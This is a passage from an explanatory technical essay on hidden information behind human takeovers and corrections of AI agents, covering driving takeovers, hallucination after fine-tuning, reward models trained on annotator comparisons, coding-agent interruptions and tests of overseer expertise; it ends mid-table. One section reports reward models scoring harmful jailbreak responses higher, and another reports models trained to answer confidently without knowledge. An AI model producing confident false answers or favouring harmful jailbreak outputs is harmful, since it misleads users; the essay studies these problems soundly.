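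The main benefit is that every patient's follow-up starts at a comparable moment. Takeover data also need a comparable starting point. If a driver takes over just before the stop line, the car must have travelled that far without a collision, so any earlier collision will count against the group without takeovers. Comparing whole approaches to the stop line with and without a takeover will therefore make takeovers look safer than they are.

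A driving team could define the trial's starting point as the moment a car comes within 50 metres of a green light. The two strategies might be to brake within two seconds or to proceed, and the outcome might be a collision in the next 20 seconds. The log would have to include every such approach, not only those with takeovers, and give precise times for the start of any takeover and for any collision.

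Even with good timing, an emulated trial at the invented junction that adjusted for everything the camera shows would still put the risk of proceeding at 0.58 per cent instead of 5, because the cue remains hidden. Unlike most doctors, engineers can often run the real trial, in a simulator or with a dummy ambulance on a closed track, and choose at random whether the car brakes or proceeds. However, they can only include the hazards they have thought of.

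### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the treatment cannot have had an effect, so any association points to bias. In 2006, Lisa Jackson and others compared older people who had received a flu vaccine with those who had not. The vaccinated group was less likely to die even before the flu season began, when the vaccine could not yet have protected anyone from flu, so they must have been healthier to begin with.

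To use this at the junction, engineers need something that braking cannot change but a hidden cue might predict. A city's dispatch log could show whether an ambulance on an emergency call was nearby in the minute before each approach. If takeovers were unrelated to ambulances, one would be nearby about equally often with and without a takeover. In the invented log, an ambulance was nearby in 67 per cent of approaches with a takeover and 1.2 per cent of the others. Because the camera view was the same in all of them, engineers could conclude from the difference that drivers were reacting to something the car had missed.

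The team would need an accurate time and position for every approach, including those without a takeover, and access to records from outside the car. Laboratory robots rarely have an equivalent of a dispatch log. The team also has to guess what kind of cue is missing, since ambulance records would not show that a driver took over after smelling hot brakes. Even if the groups differ, engineers cannot work out how far to correct the estimated risk without further assumptions.

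## Corrections of language models that rest on facts the model does not have

When people write answers to train a language model, the hidden cue can be a fact that the writer knows and the model has never learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, give the example of a question asking where Benedict is. The correct answer is Hubbard County, but the model they tested guessed states such as Louisiana and New Mexico. Training on the correct answer makes "Hubbard County" more probable after this question, but it may also teach the model to name a place whenever someone asks for one, even when it doesn't know the answer.

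In the junction example, no clone could get every row right because the same camera view called for different actions. Here the right answer never changes, so a large enough model can memorise it. The harm appears on other questions, where the model answers as confidently as the writer would but without the writer's knowledge.

The problem remains even when writers admit ignorance. Suppose they know the answers to 90 of 100 questions and write "I don't know" for the other 10, while the model could answer 60 correctly. If the gaps in their knowledge are unrelated to the model's, and nothing in the questions reveals them, a clone that samples its answers will decline about 10 questions, as the writers did, but about 6 of those will be questions it could answer. It will guess at about 36 of the 40 it can't. This is the policy averaging that Weihs and colleagues describe.

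### Where the argument comes from

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a well-known version of this argument in an April 2023 talk, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Schulman, 2023). He argued that behavioural cloning is not enough to prevent hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce as if they were facts. The Decoder reports that he separated wrong guesses from "pattern completion", in which a model fails to express uncertainty, accepts a false premise or continues an earlier mistake. Continuing a mistake is close to what theorists call delusion, where a model treats its own output as evidence from someone better informed.

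The argument is older than the talk. Gekhman and colleagues also credit it to a 2021 post by Leo Gao, *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*.

Schulman proposed to fix this with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing then scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the model's chance of being right is above 80 per cent. The person who sets these scores does not need to know which facts the model has learned, but someone still has to check the answers.

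### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman and colleagues ran a controlled test of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google language model. First they collected 170 answers from the model to each question and classed the fact as unknown if none was correct. In their dataset, 36 per cent of the facts were unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on questions that were not in the training data.

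The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on a separate validation set peaked, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its test accuracy had fallen. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Accuracy is in per cent, and K and U are the fractions of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. If half the training set consists of unknown facts, learning them all should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Measured accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0 to 38.8 per cent.

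Training on unknown facts also made the model worse at recalling facts it already had. On questions that the original model had consistently answered correctly, the model trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6 per cent at the early stopping point but only 55.8 per cent after 50 passes. Accuracy fell too, though by less, on kinds of question absent from the training data.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learned a habit of answering without grounds. The main experiment does not quite show this, because the model answered every question throughout, so it could not have started guessing more often. Learning the new facts could also have overwritten old ones.

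In another experiment, they replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". The results below are for a training set in which half the facts were unknown, after 50 passes.

| Training answer for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The model's share of correct answers fell by about 4 points, while its share of wrong answers fell by 40. But a human writer could not have produced these labels unaided, because they depend on what this model can answer, which took more than 15 million model runs to work out.

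These results all come from one model and short factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues report that Ren and others reached similar results with multiple-choice questions. They also cite a 2024 study by Kang and others, in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions much as the unfamiliar questions in their training data had been answered. That supports the idea of a learned habit and would explain why "I don't know" labels help.

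*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for mostly using one kind of task and mixing different types of knowledge in training, so it examines these separately. It also describes work by Sun and others in which models that had learned new facts became more likely to produce words from those answers in irrelevant contexts. On this account, a model trained on the Benedict question would start to produce "Hubbard County" in the wrong places. A model that had learned to guess would also name places that did not appear in its fine-tuning data. Inspecting the wrong answers might therefore distinguish the two explanations, but measuring accuracy alone can't.

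### What a reward model averages over

Developers also train chatbots on comparisons, where an annotator reads two responses and picks the better one. They train a reward model to give higher scores to the responses the annotator is more likely to pick, using the same formula that Zhu and colleagues use to compare the costs of two driving segments. They then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

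In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not an input to the reward model. This includes facts that only the annotator can observe, as well as the annotator's identity, aims and lapses of judgement. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback mostly from well-off students, who have little use for information about grants for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave that information out, although it matters greatly to the students who need it.

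Annotators can also differ in what they know. Suppose they compare three answers to a programming question. The first uses a convenient library function, the second does the same job safely with more code, and the third is a badly written version of the second. The library function has a security hole, and 40 per cent of the annotators know about it. Those who don't know value the answers at 3, 2 and 1 respectively, while those who do know value the first at −20 and the other two the same.

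| Answer | Average value | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Convenient function | −6.2 | 60% |
| Safe code | 2 | 70% |
| Badly written safe code | 1 | 20% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, a standard reward model ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The safe code comes first here only because the dataset includes the badly written version, which it always beats. If annotators with the same opinions compared only the first two answers, the convenient function would win 60 per cent of the time and get the higher score.

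If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average value. Otherwise the two can differ, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. In the programming example, if the informed annotators valued the convenient function at 0.9 instead of −20, they would make the same choices, but the function's average value would be 2.16, higher than that of the safe code.

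Average value can also be the wrong target. If only 4 per cent of annotators knew about the hole, the convenient function would have an average value of 2.08, higher than the safe code's. Students with different incomes can each be right about what helps them, but the annotators who don't know about the hole are mistaken, and the average would give their mistake 24 times the weight of the correct judgement.

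Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the hidden context does not influence which responses an annotator compares, so it is not a confounder in their theory. Feedback from real users may break that assumption. Developers who know about the security hole may ask for secure code, and so see the safe answer more often. If these developers make up 70 per cent of the people who compare it with the convenient function, the safe answer wins 70 per cent of those comparisons instead of 40 per cent. A team could remove this bias by assigning pairs to annotators at random, which is a causal intervention on what they compare, but the reward model would still have no information about the hole.

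Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context. For each response, their reward model outputs a probability distribution over scores, which should be wide where annotators disagree for reasons missing from the data. They tested it on a dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the training data did not include which criterion was used. In one version of the method, the response text explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness alone, 77 per cent for harmlessness alone, and 53 per cent for the mixture.

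They then tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher in 25.1 per cent of pairs. A version of their method that rated each response by the bottom 1 per cent of its range of scores did so in 13.4 per cent. This version was 66.2 per cent accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68.2 per cent for the standard model.

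The hidden context in this test was the annotators' aim, not a fact that only some of them knew. A wide range of values shows that annotators disagree, but not who is right. Judging by the bottom of the range would help with the security hole, because the informed annotators gave the low values. It would do harm if a command looked dangerous to most annotators and only the experts knew it was correct.

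### When users stop a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands, often after asking the user for permission. Suppose the agent proposes to update a company's database, and the user refuses because a colleague mentioned at lunch that a customer demonstration starts at three. The log contains the proposed command and the refusal, but not the reason. It may also contain no human action to copy, since the user only said no. An agent trained on such refusals could learn to avoid database updates, or to associate the refusals with something visible, such as a file name. The same could happen if the user refused because of a company policy they had read in an email.

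Users interrupt coding agents fairly often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its agent, Claude Code, interrupt it in 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns, and in a further 45.7 per cent they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. These developers are early adopters, so the rates may not hold for other users.

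Users make many corrections without writing a message. Baumann and colleagues found that users discarded almost 30 per cent of agent-written code before saving a final version. The record includes the deletion but not the reason for it, which may be that the code was wrong or that a manager had just cancelled the feature.

Data on why users correct agents are weaker than data on how often they do. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes where an agent went wrong and the user objected. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) surveyed 203 developers.

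| Study | Most relevant results | Where the reasons come from |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Of interruptions: missing technical context or corrections, 32%; slow, hanging or excessive work, 17%; changed requirements, 5% | Claude inferred them from the session |
| Tang and colleagues | Of episodes: agent ignored a clear instruction, 36%; cause unclear from the log, 27%; vague instruction, 15% | GPT-5.4 inferred them from the log |
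| Wu and colleagues | Of developers: agent misunderstood the task, 65%; chose a poor approach, 54%; changed too much, 51% | Developers reported them in a survey |

Anthropic's largest category comes closest to measuring hidden cues, but it includes both corrections based on facts the agent lacked and corrections of ordinary mistakes. Claude could also infer a reason only if the session contained some sign of it. If the user refused the database update without explaining why, Claude would have had to guess the reason or leave it unclassified.

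Tang and colleagues classify why the agent failed, which can differ from why the user objected. Their cause labels matched an expert standard 72 per cent of the time. They also excluded claims that the logs did not support, after finding that the language model sometimes attributed failures to the agent because it lacked context. This makes the remaining episodes more reliable, but it may also have removed some corrections based on hidden cues. The 27 per cent with an unclear cause could include more of these corrections, as well as failures that depended on project files missing from the log.

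The survey includes developers' own reasons, but its percentages are shares of developers, not of corrections. The answers also describe what the agent did wrong, not what the developer knew. For example, a developer who refused the database update might have chosen "misunderstood the task" even though the agent had understood it. One respondent did mention spending more time "explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions", which suggests that missing information was part of the problem.

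None of these four studies isolates corrections based on facts the agent did not have, a gap they share with California's disengagement reports.

Approvals are also hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues found that 64 per cent of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Anthropic reports that its most experienced users let Claude Code run without manual approval in more than 40 per cent of sessions. A training method that treats the absence of a correction as approval, as Korkmaz and Bıyık's does for robots, would count many actions as approved when nobody had examined them.

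A coding agent, unlike the car at the junction, can ask the person who has the missing fact. Suppose an event such as the demonstration makes a database update harmful on one day in five, with a loss of 50, and asking the user carries a loss of 1. Updating without asking then has an average loss of 10, so it is worth asking every time. The user's answer also adds the reason to the record, so later training can use it.

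Agents may not ask often enough. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks, but Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, and agents in their study asked questions in only about 3 per cent of turns. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but the instruction to update the database was clear and gave no hint of the demonstration. A fixed rule to check before certain kinds of change would work better in this case. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, whether or not any information seemed to be missing.

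## Testing whether takeovers can be predicted from the agent's own observations

Engineers can look for hidden cues by training two models to predict takeovers. The first gets everything the agent observes, including its recent history, and the second also gets information the agent lacks. If the second model predicts takeovers better on new drives, the overseers were probably responding to that information or to something correlated with it. For the siren scene, the extra information could be sound from a microphone that isn't connected to the driving software.

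Entropy measures how uncertain an event is. For an event with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If a predictor's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, the entropy is also the lowest average loss it can reach. At the invented junction, the overseer takes over in 13.5 per cent of approaches, so a predictor with only the camera view cannot get below H(0.135) = 0.571 bits. One that also knows whether there is a siren can reach

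0.1 × H(0.9) + 0.9 × H(0.05) = 0.305 bits

The siren therefore removes 0.266 bits, nearly half of the uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty comes from sirens the overseer missed and stops the overseer made when there was no siren.

| Information added to the camera view | Uncertainty left (bits) | Uncertainty removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.571 | – |
| Hospital sign | 0.543 | 0.028 |
| Siren detector with the error rates assumed earlier | 0.361 | 0.210 |
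| Whether there is a siren | 0.305 | 0.266 |

The hospital sign removes a little uncertainty even though the overseer ignores it, so better prediction doesn't prove that overseers used the added information. Real models also have higher losses than these minimums. A weak first model makes the extra information look more valuable than it is, and a weak second model makes it look less valuable.

### What the unpredictable part can mean

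A takeover that the first model fails to predict may be due to a hidden cue or to noise. Suppose a different overseer ignores sirens and takes over at random in 13.5 per cent of approaches. The lowest possible loss from the camera view is again 0.571 bits, so the loss alone cannot distinguish this overseer from the one who listens for sirens.

The amount of noise can also change over time. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that safety drivers' ability to supervise varies in complex ways as the software develops, which makes this noise hard to filter out of disengagement data. A model trained on drives with one software version may therefore predict takeovers poorly with the next, even if the overseers' information has not changed.

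The third possibility is that the cause was in the data and the model missed it. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers by people using driver assistance. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the video showed a relevant vehicle that was missing from the tracking data, appeared in it late, or did not match it. A predictor given only the tracking data could not have detected some of these vehicles, but a good enough video model could have.

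### Predicting real disengagements

In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict takeovers, using 162 hours of assisted and manual driving by 150 people. Each model used five seconds of data to predict whether the driver would take over within the next three seconds. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure for rare events. Random guessing scores roughly the share of positive cases on this measure.

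| Inputs to the same type of model | Score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle data, including the driver's pedals and steering | 0.478 | 0.120 |
| The same without the driver's inputs, ending at least 1 second before the driver acts | 0.056 | 0.035 |

Most of the first score therefore came from detecting takeovers that had already begun. Without the driver's inputs, neither video models nor windows of up to 60 seconds raised the score above 0.070.

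Wang and colleagues conclude that the data probably lack the information needed to predict takeovers, because the same models did well when they had the driver's inputs. This argument is only partly convincing, because recognising that a driver has pressed the brake is much easier than working out from a street scene why someone is about to press it. The test without driver inputs also contained only 92 takeovers, although a second set of 160 gave similar results.

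The information an agent lacks isn't always about danger. Wang and Zhou sorted 16,446 takeovers from a separate dataset and found that 60 per cent accompanied turns, lane changes, or stops for traffic lights and signs. A driver who takes over to leave the motorway may be acting on a destination that the driving software doesn't have. The destination is a hidden cue, but a policy that imitated this takeover would learn nothing about hazards.

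Takeovers are easier to predict when the likely reason for them is in the data. Wang and Zhou studied 1,887 episodes in which a car with driver assistance was closing on the vehicle ahead, 308 of which ended in a disengagement within three seconds. Their model used the cars' motion but not the driver's pedals or steering. It scored a randomly chosen quarter-second that ended in a disengagement higher than one that did not about 76 per cent of the time. They selected only episodes in which the car was closing, so the result does not apply to takeovers in general.

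Their data also show why the inputs must stop well before the logged takeover. In 65.6 per cent of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the system recorded the disengagement. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, but a model can learn a lot from one frame with the brake pedal already down.

Accuracy can also overstate how well a model predicts takeovers. *DeepTake* (2020) reports 96 per cent accuracy in predicting drivers' intention to take over, using vehicle data, wearable sensors and a survey completed before the drive. In the test without driver inputs above, a model that never predicted a takeover would have been right 96.5 per cent of the time. Wearable sensors could still help to find cues the agent can't observe. If a driver's pulse rises before takeovers that the road data can't predict, the driver may have noticed something, or may just be nervous.

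### Asking a second overseer

Suppose a second person rides in the car with a button that records when they would take over but does not control the car. If both people react to sirens as the invented overseer does, and their errors are unrelated, both decide to take over in

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 8.3 per cent of approaches

If the two overseers each took over in 13.5 per cent of approaches for unrelated reasons, both would take over in only 0.135², or 1.8 per cent, of approaches. In 200 approaches, that is about 4 joint takeovers rather than about 17.

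The size of the excess also measures how strongly the hidden cue affects takeovers. If T is a takeover, and two overseers have the same habits and independent errors, then

P(both T | o) − P(T | o)² = Var[P(T | o, u) | o]

The right-hand side is the variance of the takeover probability across values of the hidden cue u. At the junction this variance is 0.065, which is 56 per cent of the takeover decision's total variance of 0.135 × 0.865 = 0.117. On real roads, where the view keeps changing, engineers can compare the rate of joint decisions with the average of the predictor's squared takeover probability.

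The second person must decide without noticing the first one's reaction. Everyone in the car feels the driver brake, so only presses before that moment count. Engineers could instead show recorded drives to two people in separate rooms and stop each recording before the takeover, but those people could respond only to cues in the recording. Shared noise is also a problem, because a thunderclap could startle both people, and both might be jumpy at the end of a long shift.

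If the two overseers agree more often than the predictor implies, individual error cannot be the whole explanation, but the predictor may still have missed something visible. For example, both people would brake for a pedestrian the predictor failed to recognise. To check, engineers can show a third person only the agent's camera feed. If that person also wants to brake, the reason was probably in the images and the predictor needs improvement. At the siren junction, the third person could not hear the siren, so they would press the button no more often on approaches with a siren than on those without one.

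### Comparing decisions with outcomes

Even a reaction that two overseers share may have nothing to do with danger. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed ExpertTest to find out whether people's decisions contain information about outcomes that the recorded data lack. Let X be the recorded information, D the person's decision and Y the outcome. The null hypothesis is

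Y ⊥ D | X

This means that D and Y are independent given X, so that once X is known, the decision provides no further information about the outcome. The test has four steps:

1. Choose L pairs of cases with recorded information as similar as possible.
2. In each pair, swap the two decisions with probability one half and leave the outcomes where they are. Repeat this for the whole dataset to make K artificial datasets.
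3. Count how often the decisions fail to match the outcomes in each dataset. For takeovers, a mismatch would be a takeover without a hazard or a hazard without a takeover.
4. Calculate τ, the share of artificial datasets with fewer mismatches than the real one, breaking ties at random.

If the null hypothesis is true and the cases in each pair are identical, swapping makes no systematic difference, so a small τ is evidence that the person used information missing from X. Apart from a correction for the limited number of artificial datasets, τ is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the null hypothesis were true.

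Pairs are rarely identical, so Alur and colleagues prove a bound on the rate of false alarms:

P(τ ≤ α) ≤ α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1)

Here α is the chosen threshold. Under the null hypothesis, each pair has some true probability that its two decisions would have been swapped, and ε is the largest distance between that probability and one half. If the pairs match exactly, ε is 0 and the middle term disappears. But with 100 pairs, even an ε of 0.001 can add as much as 0.095 to the false-alarm rate. More pairs make the test better at detecting hidden information, but the analyst has to accept worse matches to get them.

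Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding seen in three hospitals' emergency departments between 2014 and 2018. X contained the nine characteristics that make up the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. D was the physician's decision to admit or discharge the patient. Y indicated whether the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days. The researchers made 1,000 artificial datasets for each number of pairs.

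| Pairs | Swaps that add mismatches | Swaps that remove mismatches | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

A swap matters only if the two patients differ in both decision and outcome, so only six of the first 100 pairs were useful comparisons. In the rows with up to 1,000 pairs, the patients in each pair had identical values for all nine characteristics. In the last row, 265 pairs did not match exactly.

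The physicians therefore appear to have had information that the score lacked. They may have asked patients about blood thinners, which the score leaves out. Yet the score was arguably more accurate. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have agreed with the outcome for 60 per cent of patients, compared with 55 per cent for the physicians' decisions. It would still have admitted 98 per cent of the patients who had a bad outcome, compared with the physicians' 99 per cent. Similarly, an overseer who brakes far too often may still have information that the car lacks.

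Admission itself could have caused some of the dependence, because a patient in hospital is easier to treat urgently. Alur and colleagues argue that this is a small problem here, because specialists usually decided on urgent treatment separately and the readmission data cover patients whom physicians had wrongly sent home. They acknowledge that the test does not handle decisions that affect the outcome.

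### When the takeover changes the outcome

A takeover is meant to change the outcome, so takeovers and collisions can be strongly dependent even when the overseer has no hidden information. With the overseer who takes over at random in 13.5 per cent of approaches, the car never collides after a takeover, but it collides in about 43 of the 865 approaches in which it proceeds. The overseer who listens for sirens produces the same pattern with fewer collisions.

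Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted ExpertTest to decisions that may affect outcomes and called the result ExpertTest*. They studied records of 3,507 meetings between advisers at Georgia State University and 424 students. For each of 20 kinds of advice, they tested whether giving it was associated with a grade average of at least 3.5 that term or with enrolment in the next. They tested for associations in both directions, because advisers may give the most help to students who are likely to do badly anyway.

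| Advice | Associated outcome | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a degree plan | Higher grades | 0.040 |
| Schedule an appointment | Lower grades | 0.040 |
| Correct a course schedule | Lower grades | 0.050 |
| Address problems with progress | Lower grades | 0.050 |
| Follow a recommended schedule | Enrolment next term | 0.040 |

These five kinds made up 67 per cent of the recorded advice. Schechtman and colleagues call this share "plausibly" expert because they prove that recorded features, actions and outcomes alone cannot establish that advisers targeted their help well. Dependence shows only that the advice changed some outcomes, that hidden information influenced some of the advice, or both.

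The advisers' notes provide some of the missing evidence. One adviser arranged a student's classes close together because a health condition made walking difficult. But the notes also record students asking for help with next term's schedule, and these students probably intend to return whatever the adviser recommends. Another weakness of the test is that it matched students on the semester and on information from when they first enrolled, so an adviser's reaction to last term's grades would count as a response to hidden information even though the university had those grades on file.

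For takeovers, engineers can replace the actual outcome with a hazard label for whether the car would have collided had it proceeded. They could produce the labels by replaying approaches in simulation. If the labels were correct at the invented junction, 45 of the 135 takeovers and 5 of the other 865 approaches would count as hazards. Among 500 random pairs, about 39 swaps would add mismatches and, on average, fewer than one would remove them, so ExpertTest would easily detect the overseer's hidden information.

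Engineers have to label every approach by the same method, because if they used replay for approaches that ended in a takeover and actual collisions for the rest, the takeover would still influence the label. If the replay omits the ambulance, the test will probably find nothing.

A silent second overseer avoids the need for replay, because pressing a disconnected button cannot prevent a collision. In the invented example, a collision would follow 3.3 per cent of approaches with a silent press and 0.06 per cent without one. But 1,000 approaches would include only 5 collisions, so engineers would need to record much more driving or count near misses as well.

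Randomised handovers would give a clearer answer. The overseer presses a button to request control, and a random draw decides whether the system grants it. Engineers then look only at approaches in which the car stayed in control. At the junction, the car would collide in 33 per cent of approaches with a refused request and 0.58 per cent of those without a request. If the overseer made requests at random, both rates would be 5 per cent. Refusing requests on a public road would be indefensible, so the experiment should be run in a simulator or on a closed track.

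### Why no test works in every case

ExpertTest and ExpertTest* are tests of conditional independence. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) prove a limit on such tests when the recorded information is continuous. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below α for every distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, its chance of detecting any real dependence is also at most α.

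No two camera images are exactly alike, so an apparent hidden cue could be some fine visual detail that affects both the takeover and the danger. The analyst therefore has to assume something about how smoothly behaviour changes from one image to the next, as ExpertTest does when it pairs similar cases.

The theorem does not apply when X has only a few possible values, because the analyst can then run an ordinary independence test within each value. The physicians' study came close to this case because it had enough patients who matched exactly on nine coded characteristics. Shah and Peters also note that a valid test is possible if the analyst knows the exact probability of each decision given X, but nobody knows these probabilities for a human overseer.

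They propose a test that uses two prediction models. For takeovers, one model would predict the takeover from the observation, and the other would predict the hazard label from the same observation. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the actual value and multiplies the two errors. If the average product differs clearly from zero, the takeover and the hazard are related in a way that the observation does not explain. At the invented junction, with correct hazard labels, the average would be 0.038, about seven standard errors from zero after 1,000 approaches.

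This test is valid if both models become accurate quickly enough as the data grow. If both miss the same visible pedestrian, their errors will be related and the test will falsely indicate hidden information. It can also miss real dependence when positive and negative products of their errors cancel out. Engineers can check any of these tests by removing a known cue, such as the view from a side camera, and seeing whether the test detects it. If it doesn't, it is unlikely to detect a siren that only the overseer can hear.

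### A protocol for takeover logs

Before looking at the results, engineers should fix the predictor's inputs, the rule for pairing cases and the threshold for significance. They should end the inputs before the overseer's first movement and evaluate the predictor on drivers who are absent from its training data. They should also pair approaches with the same software version and, where possible, the same driver. They can then interpret the results as follows:

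| Test | Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Add a possible cue to the predictor | Clear improvement | Overseers respond to the cue or to something that accompanies it |
| | No improvement | The predictor gains little from this cue as recorded, but there may be others |
| Add a silent second overseer | More agreement than the predictor implies | The overseers share a reason that the predictor missed, which may be visible or irrelevant to danger |
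| | No extra agreement | Individual error may explain most of the remainder, unless only one overseer noticed the cue |
| Show a third person only the agent's camera feed | This person also wants to take over | The reason is probably in the images, so engineers should improve the model |
| | This person does not | A hidden cue is more likely, though sensors can register things that people miss |
| Compare decisions with hazard labels that takeovers cannot affect | Dependence | The decisions contain information about danger that the matching or the models did not capture |
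| | No clear dependence | The takeovers may be noise, or the labels may contain too few hazards or omit the relevant ones |

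## Recording what the overseer perceived and why they acted

Tests can show that overseers probably respond to information the agent lacks, but the tests don't add that information to the data. Engineers can add it by tracking the overseer's eyes, asking for reasons, or giving the agent the missing variable as an input. They can also limit the overseer to what the agent observes. It matters a lot whether the agent will still receive the new signal when it works alone, as a self-driving car would from a microphone but not from an eye tracker that records the safety driver.

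### Eye tracking

People tend to look at what they need for their next action, so their gaze can show which parts of an image matter. Researchers first used gaze this way on Atari games. AGIL (2018) gave the policy a second copy of each image, filtered to keep the places where the player had looked, and CGL (2021) penalised a policy for ignoring those places.

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use gaze specifically against causal confusion. They recorded new games because policies cloned from an existing gaze dataset scored poorly, possibly because its players were not good enough. Their method has four steps:

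1. An eye tracker under the monitor records the point (x_i, y_i) where the person is looking in each frame i.
2. Software turns these points into a mask g_i, an image that is bright where the person looked. It adds up a round blob for each nearby frame and rescales the total to between 0 and 1:

   Σ_j α^|j| N([x_{i+j}, y_{i+j}], γ²β^(−2|j|) I)

   Here j runs from −k to k, γ sets the width of the blobs, and α and β are below 1, so looks from more distant frames count less and spread wider. With the Atari setting of α = 0.7, a look five frames away has 17 per cent of the weight of the current one.
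3. The policy's image encoder ψ produces a coarse map of how strongly it responds to each part of the image. A fixed calculation φ averages the size of these responses, normalises them and enlarges the map to the size of the image.
4. Training minimises the usual cloning loss plus a penalty for differences between the two maps:

   L = L_BC + λ · (1/NM) Σ_i ‖φ(ψ(o_i)) − g_i‖²

   N is the number of frames, M the number of pixels, and λ the strength of the penalty.

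Afterwards the policy needs only the image. The method assumes that misleading features do not affect where people look. If a driver watches the pedestrian and ignores the dashboard, the mask gives more weight to the pedestrian than to the brake light. But a driver who checks the speedometer before braking may produce a mask that includes the brake light beside it.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues collected 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games and tested each game with and without the player's previous action on the screen. The table gives the average gain in score over plain cloning.

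| Method | Ordinary games | Previous action on screen |
|---|---|---|
| GRIL (predicts gaze as well as actions) | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO (hides whole objects at random, without gaze) | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| OREO with GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| GMD (uses gaze to guide dropout) | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GMD with GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% |

Gaze helped most where there was a misleading feature to ignore, and it added to the benefit of the two dropout methods. But it did not remove the problem, since in 11 of the 15 games GABRIL with the previous action on screen still scored lower than plain cloning with that action hidden. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also note that their method does not address the copycat problem.

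They then recorded 71 minutes of driving in CARLA, a driving simulator. GABRIL improved on cloning by 8.2 per cent on routes from the training data and by 8.5 per cent on routes with new weather and lighting. However, they trained only one model per method. The paper's headline figures, 179 per cent for Atari and 76 per cent for CARLA, are much larger because they compare GABRIL's gain over cloning with the gains of other methods.

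Results on robots are mixed. In *Look, Focus, Act*, Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tracked an operator's eyes inside a headset and trained a robot to predict where the operator would look. The robot then processed that area in fine detail and the rest coarsely, which cut the computation for image processing by 94 per cent. In simulation, with distracting objects on the table, success at threading a needle rose from 48 to 70 per cent. On a real robot with distractors, success at dropping a ball through a hoop rose from 48 to 56 per cent, but success at inserting a toothbrush into a hole fell from 18 to 14 per cent.

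Gaze can even do harm, as Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, found when they compared gaze from different ways of demonstrating a task. They used each set of gaze data to train a robot to pick up a fork and put it in a cup. These are the success rates over 16 trials with unfamiliar objects nearby:

| Source of the gaze data | Picking up | Placing |
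|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| People using their own hands | 68.8% | 81.3% |
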